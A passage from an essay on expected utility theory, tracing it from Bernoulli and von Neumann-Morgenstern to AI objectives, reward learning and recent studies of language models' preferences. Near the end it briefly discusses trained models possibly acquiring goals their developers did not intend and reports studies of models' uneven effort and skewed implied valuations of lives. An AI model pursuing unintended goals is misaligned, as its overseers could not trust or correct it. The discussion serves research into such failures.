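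Russell illustrates transitivity with pizza. If you prefer plain to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage, then whichever of these pizzas a robot brings you, you will want to exchange it for another. He also explains that, of two lotteries with the same two prizes, you should prefer the one with the higher chance of the better prize. He does not discuss independence, the axiom that caused most of the later controversy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it separately either. They treated lotteries that a person finds equally good as a single object, and in the early 1950s economists realised that this assumed independence.

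### Reading utilities off a bet

Russell's question to his students shows how to find these utilities. They wanted about a 50 per cent chance of $1 billion before they would give up a certain $10 million. Since we can choose the zero point and the unit, let the utility of winning nothing be 0 and the utility of winning $1 billion be 1. The gamble's expected utility is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

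The students find the $10 million equally good, so its utility must also be 0.5.

So far we have only restated their answer, but we can use it to predict other choices. Suppose we offer them either a 50 per cent chance of $10 million or a 30 per cent chance of $1 billion. The expected utilities are 0.25 and 0.30, so they should choose the second. This follows from independence, because if $10 million is as good as a 50 per cent chance of $1 billion, then a 50 per cent chance of $10 million must be as good as a 25 per cent chance of $1 billion.

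The proof of the theorem uses the same substitution. We replace every outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst outcome. The whole lottery then reduces to a single gamble between those two, and the chance of getting the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility.

Bernoulli can calculate a utility for the $10 million without asking anyone. If someone owns $50,000, winning $10 million multiplies her wealth by 201 and winning $1 billion multiplies it by 20,001. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the utility of $10 million is

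log 201 / log 20,001 ≈ 0.54

This is close to the students' 0.5, but their figure describes what they say they would choose, while Bernoulli's depends on his postulate about how utility grows with wealth, which could be wrong. Cramer's square-root function would have given 0.1.

If the students had asked for a 90 per cent chance, von Neumann and Morgenstern would have recorded a utility of 0.9. To get 0.9 from his logarithm, Bernoulli would have had to assume that each student owned about a billionth of a cent. More sensibly, he could have told them they were being too cautious, or admitted that his curve didn't fit them.

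The students were only answering a hypothetical question, and none of them had $10 million to lose. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn notes that some behavioural scientists accept only actual choices as evidence of preference. He does not adopt this restriction, but if we did, the students' answers to Russell's bet would not count as evidence of their preferences.

Russell says that it took two centuries to work out the implications of inferring utilities from preferences, but the method itself came from Ramsey and from von Neumann and Morgenstern. It limits what utility can explain. Bernoulli can say that the poor man should sell his lottery ticket because a second ten thousand ducats would do him less good than the first. But we can't explain why the students want a 50 per cent chance by saying that $10 million has a utility of 0.5, because we inferred that figure from their preference.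 Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes it legitimate to calculate with expectations.

Russell accepts this when he discusses the modern theory. He imagines a cyclist with no brakes who must hit one wall at ten miles an hour or another at twenty. She picks the slower crash without calculating anything, and her choice still maximises expected utility. He calls this "a purely external description of a rational entity". But if designers write a utility function into a machine and the machine calculates with it, the function partly causes the machine's behaviour. The theorem doesn't require a rational agent to work this way.

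### What did the new utility measure?

Economists had only just given up measuring satisfaction, and many wondered whether von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought it back. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that people only have to behave as if they were maximising expected utility, much as an expert billiards player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion. They drew a utility curve that bends down, then up, then down again as income rises, to fit the fact that the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Bernoulli's curve only bends down, so he had to call accepting even a fair bet irrational.

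Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, argued in 1954 that the old and the new utility came from different kinds of evidence and need not agree. Suppose a woman says that $10 million would give her nine-tenths of the satisfaction of a billion, but she enjoys risk and is indifferent between the $10 million and an even chance of the billion. The $10 million has a utility of 0.9 for her if utility means satisfaction, but 0.5 if it means von Neumann and Morgenstern's number. A follower of Bernoulli would say she was choosing badly, but she has broken none of the four axioms. William Baumol made a similar distinction in his 1958 article *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*. The purpose of the new numbers is to rank lotteries, even though they look like measurements of how much someone wants a thing.

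Other economists did treat the new utility as a measure of welfare. In 1955 John Harsanyi used it to add up the good of different people. Beyond the axioms, he had to assume that the risks people will take for an outcome show how good it is for them, and he needed a way to compare one person's units with another's. According to Moscati, economists and philosophers still disagree about what the numbers mean. He thinks expected utility is best understood as an "as-if" model.

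### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais objected to the theory itself. In 1953 he published two pairs of choices, which are easiest to compare if we imagine drawing one of a hundred tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

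Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C, since an 11 per cent chance of winning is hardly better than a 10 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring A to B means that

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500)

and preferring D to C means the reverse. No utility function of any shape can fit both choices. Bernoulli's logarithm recommends B and D to anyone who owns more than about ten francs.

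Savage admitted in his 1954 book that he had first chosen A and D himself. He then set the options out in a table like this one. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so he thought they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. He decided that he really preferred C to D, and that by changing his mind he had corrected an error.

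Allais did not think it was an error. Tickets 12 to 100 make A certain, and he thought it reasonable to value certainty for its own sake. Savage's argument works only if we may judge each group of tickets separately, which independence assumes and Allais denied. Allais believed that satisfaction could be measured, much as Bernoulli had. But he thought a rational person could care about how widely the possible satisfactions were spread as well as about their average.

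Russell cites Allais among the standard references on human irrationality. Allais drew a different conclusion, and his paper's title refers to "l'homme rationnel", the rational man. In response to the experimental evidence, Russell says he isn't defending the theory as a model of how people behave. People can't even find the right moves on a chessboard, so their choices will often fail to reflect what they want. This explains mistakes, but someone who still wants A and D after looking at the table may not be making a mistake.

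Moscati reports that evidence from experiments has accumulated since the 1970s against expected utility as a description of how people choose. Psychologists and economists have proposed several rivals, including prospect theory, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly, as Menger had suggested. None has become as widely accepted as expected utility once was, and most philosophers still accept expected utility as the standard for rational choice.

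### How Bernoulli became an ancestor

Bernoulli's paper did not appear in English until 1954, ten years after *Theory of Games*. The journal *Econometrica* published a translation by the economist Louise Sommer because the paper had come up so often in recent discussion. A note at the end credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with arousing this interest. Menger advised Sommer and wrote four of the footnotes, and Baumol helped her interpret the paper "in the light of modern econometrics".

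Sommer and Menger modernised Bernoulli a little. Bernoulli had counted equally likely cases, and he called their number N even in a game that might never end. Menger explains in a footnote that N is meaningless when there are infinitely many cases, and redoes the calculation with probabilities. Baccini thinks that the word "utility", which Sommer used for Bernoulli's *emolumentum*, gave the theory "a modern flavor". A reader who came to the paper from *Theory of Games* would have found the same word and formula, and could easily have taken Bernoulli's utility for von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

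Before Sommer, Alfred Pringsheim had also presented Bernoulli as a forerunner. He translated the paper into German in 1896, when the theory of marginal utility was still fairly new, and called it *The Foundation of the Modern Theory of Value*.

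## Did AI really take over decision theory's assumptions?

Expected utility theory assumes that someone has already chosen the goals, that an uncertain option is worth the average of its possible outcomes, that a single number can express how good an outcome is, and that the preferences behind the number are coherent. By Russell's own account, most AI researchers worked for about thirty years with only the first assumption, although his history might suggest that they took all four from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

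### Goals that a program either met or missed

Until the 1980s, Russell writes, most AI researchers assumed that a program could observe its world completely and predict the result of every action. They gave the program a goal, which any state of the world either satisfies or doesn't, and sometimes a cost to keep low while reaching it. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed programs that would reason logically from general knowledge to conclusions such as "doing A, B and C will achieve G". Engineers at the research institute SRI built a mobile robot, Shakey, on this principle. Shakey received a goal, turned camera images into logical statements about its surroundings, deduced a plan that was guaranteed to work if those statements were true, and carried it out. It did this without probabilities or utilities. Russell calls Shakey "living" proof that Aristotle was at least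 partly right about human thought and action.

Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, knew the economists' theory and rejected it as an account of real decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that nobody has the knowledge or the computing power to find the best option. As Naudé (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Simon wanted to replace the economists' ideal agent with one of limited knowledge and ability. This agent sets a standard for what is good enough and takes the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the probability of a better one next month. In Simon's simplest version, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, much like Shakey's goals. He also allowed for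 outcomes whose value has several components that a person cannot combine into one number.

Naudé, an economist, says AI scientists turned to rational choice theory because they wanted machines to make rational decisions. He quotes a 2015 description of their aim as "a synthetic homo economicus". That description fits the field's later textbooks better than its early programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an exception because it learned from the rewards of winning and losing.

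### How probability and expectation came in

Goals are harder to use when a plan might fail. A machine that only maximises the probability of reaching its goal may take excessive precautions, like Russell's example of a traveller who leaves for the airport days early with an armed escort. To avoid such plans, the machine must take into account how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how likely each is.

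In the 1980s, builders of expert systems (programs that imitated a specialist's judgment) often used improvised rules for combining uncertain evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them a practical way to use probability instead. His Bayesian networks record which variables depend directly on which others. A full table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, but a Bayesian network needs at most 240 numbers if each variable depends directly on no more than three others.

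A Bayesian network can give the probability that a patient has a disease, but a doctor also has to decide whether to treat it. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), by Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion, describes influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities to a network so that a program can compute the choice with the highest expected utility. The debt to von Neumann and Morgenstern is plain here, because the paper draws on decision analysis, which applies their utility axioms to practical problems.

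Optimisation had already reached neighbouring fields by other routes. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated the choice of a statistical method as a decision with a loss, which depends on what the statistician concludes and on what is true. Wald had taken part in Menger's colloquium in Vienna, and he used von Neumann's theory of games against an opponent, but not the utility axioms. One of his rules was to choose the method whose expected loss is smallest in the worst case, which doesn't require a probability for each possible truth. Machine learning inherited loss functions from statistics, along with the need to choose them well. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled two people as gorillas. Russell thinks its algorithm had almost certainly counted every error as equally bad, so mistaking a person for a gorilla was no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier.

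Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed dynamic programming in the 1950s for making sequences of decisions. A shopkeeper ordering stock, for example, has to consider both this week's profit and what will be left on the shelves next week. Bellman's method gives each situation a value, equal to the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next situation. He could start from a reward function without asking whose preferences it represented. Reinforcement learning extends his approach to problems far too large for his original method. Russell acknowledges in his 2022 essay that this line of research began in economics and operations research.

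Histories by other AI researchers also give these fields a large part. In their 2023 history of learning from human feedback, Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick go back to the *Port-Royal Logic*, as Russell does, but also follow control theory and the psychology of reinforcement. They stress that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing. Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, starts *The Irrational Decision* (2026) in the 1940s, with mathematicians who wanted computers to make ideal decisions under uncertainty. Both accounts make it hard to see AI's use of expectation as inherited from Bernoulli alone.

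This variety raises the question of whether there was ever a standard model. In *Book review*, a LessWrong reviewer of *Human Compatible* wasn't sure how standard the model was, since no group of experts was promoting it and few people defended it against Russell. A commenter replied that nobody had deliberately adopted the model, but that nearly every algorithm the field produces assumes some specification of the goal. The only exception the commenter named was research on human–robot interaction. Russell argues much the same, counting goals, costs, losses and rewards all as fixed objectives.

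That is a fair defence of the name, but it weakens the case that the standard model came from decision theory. If Shakey counts as an example, the model requires only a fixed objective, and Bernoulli and von Neumann contributed nothing essential to it.

### From preferences to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning comes closest to using all four assumptions. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the discount factor is γ, the system learns to maximise the expected value of

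r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish this. It can give a utility to a whole history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end, but that utility need not be a sum of separate rewards for each step.

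Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the extra axiom that closes the gap. Suppose someone values one possible future, A, at 30 and another, B, at 20. Now put the same step, *t*, in front of both. The axiom requires the step to shrink the difference between any two futures by the same factor. If that factor is 0.9, then *t* followed by A must be worth 9 more than *t* followed by B. To get a reward out of this, let B be a future in which nothing more happens, with a utility of 0. Then

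u(*t*, then A) = u(*t* alone) + γu(A)

The first term on the right is the reward for the step. Applying the equation again to the first step of A, and then to each later step, turns the utility of the whole history into a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount factor may differ from step to step. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with a stricter axiom, which yields an undiscounted sum.

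Reasonable preferences can violate the new axiom. Suppose I want fish for one meal today and pasta for the other, in either order, so at dinner I prefer whichever dish I didn't have at lunch. If the reward for dinner depends only on what I eat at dinner, it can't favor pasta after a fish lunch and fish after a pasta lunch. A designer can fix this by having the system keep track of lunch and giving "fish after pasta" a different reward from "fish after fish". So the axiom limits what a reward can express given what the system keeps track of, and a designer can often loosen that limit by having the system track more.

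Limits on averages cause trouble for one of the original axioms, independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, but a taxi company will do. It wants the highest expected earnings, provided that its expected energy use stays within budget:

| Route | Earnings | Energy use compared with budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | exactly on budget |
| B | $20 | 1 unit over |
| C | $0 | 1 unit under |

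Between A and B, the company has to choose A. But suppose a coin toss will send the taxi along C half the time, whatever the company decides. Choosing B for the other half now meets the budget on average and earns $10, while choosing A earns $5. The company therefore switches to B, although under the independence axiom, adding the same chance of C to both options should not change its choice. No single reward function can represent this policy across all such choices.

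Discounting also changes the St. Petersburg game. Suppose each toss takes one step, the first toss is undiscounted, and γ is 0.9. A first head on toss *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, which the discount multiplies by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The expected total is

½ + ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9² + … = ½ ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5

A reinforcement learner with money as its reward would therefore value the game at 5 ducats. Unlike Bernoulli's answer, this value doesn't depend on Paul's wealth, because the discount makes later ducats worth less to everyone. If Peter made all the tosses within a single step, the value would be infinite again.

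The sum would also be infinite if the prize tripled with each toss, since every term would be 1.35 times the one before. Any discount factor below 1 fails if prizes grow fast enough, just as Bernoulli's logarithm fails in Menger's game. Theorists of reinforcement learning usually avoid the problem by assuming that rewards are bounded, which in effect adopts Menger's limit on utility. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10 when γ is 0.9.

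A single number also leaves no room for options that a person can't compare. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two had equal utilities, an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but it may not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts Sutton's hypothesis has to exclude such cases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

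In a reply that Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell addresses a related worry about people with conflicting values. He says a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would respect those differences because it would give weight to what each person prefers. This covers disagreement between people, but not the person torn between law and music. Adding up utilities also requires a common unit, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply.

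### How developers train language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. The loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Reducing this loss is a fixed objective in Russell's sense, but the loss measures how well the model predicts text and doesn't rank states of the world.

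Developers then often train the model on human judgments. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number. A common method assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If A's reward is 1 higher, people should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher expected rewards.

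The formula resembles expected utility, but the numbers come from a different source. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would measure a preference by the risks someone would take to satisfy it. A reward model measures how reliably raters pick one answer over another, so a trivial improvement that every rater notices can raise the score more than an important one they disagree about. The raters' combined preferences can also be incoherent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score.

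For tasks such as programming, developers can also reward a model when an automatic check finds that its answer is correct. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the probability of success. The objective is again a goal that the machine either meets or misses, and Russell's warning about the airport applies here too.

None of these methods guarantees that the finished model pursues the objective its developers used in training. Russell made a similar point about simpler systems in 2019. A blink protects the eye, but nothing in the reflex represents that purpose. Training likewise preserves whatever behaviour reduced the loss or raised the reward, and the model may act differently in new situations. In his 2022 essay, Russell expected the dangerous objectives to be ones "that we ourselves have inserted". In talks since 2023, he has also said that a model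 trained to imitate people's writing may acquire the kinds of goals that led people to write it.

### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to allow for models that favour one position.

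They then looked for cycles among three outcomes, like the one in Russell's pizza example. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

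Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the same shape Bernoulli proposed for money. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve rather than a constant discount factor. On a hyperbolic curve, the discount per month starts high and falls as the delay grows. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 arrives.

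*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges the finding about nationalities. It tested the suspicion that the finding arose because the models had no way to express indifference, by presenting the same pairs of countries with and without a neutral option. The national preferences appeared when the models had to pick a side, so the paper warns against inferring values from forced choices. Indifference would not itself make a model incoherent, since completeness allows it. But the ten-to-one exchange rate may reflect the question format more than how a model would treat people.

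In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between tasks and start work on the ones they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer (correlation −0.67). Part of this trend may come from weaker models' tendency to pick the option in a particular position. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with thirteen models. Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The researchers doubt that developers trained this preference deliberately, since many customers want AI for tedious work.

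A coherent ranking may still have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries, including essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also did worse work when the money would go to a plainly harmful cause. An expected-utility maximiser that could improve its chances by working harder should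 have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highest, unless the disutility of the effort outweighed the expected benefit.

Medical decisions allow a more direct test of how models handle risk. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. The researchers included Horvitz, who had helped bring decision theory into expert systems in 1988. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which weights on missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals best explained each model's decisions. For example, if deferring isn't possible and a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 10 per cent. The models were substantially but not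 perfectly consistent. They were poor at describing the weights that their decisions implied, and at adopting different weights when asked.

Russell's alternative needs a machine to work out what someone else wants, and models do this inconsistently too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. If one flight is worth $400 to the person and another $300, they should be indifferent when the first costs $100 more. The models' two kinds of answer often differed widely, even after the researchers averaged repeated answers, and no single utility function could fit them all. A booking assistant that relied on these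 answers could recommend a different flight depending on which question its designers asked.
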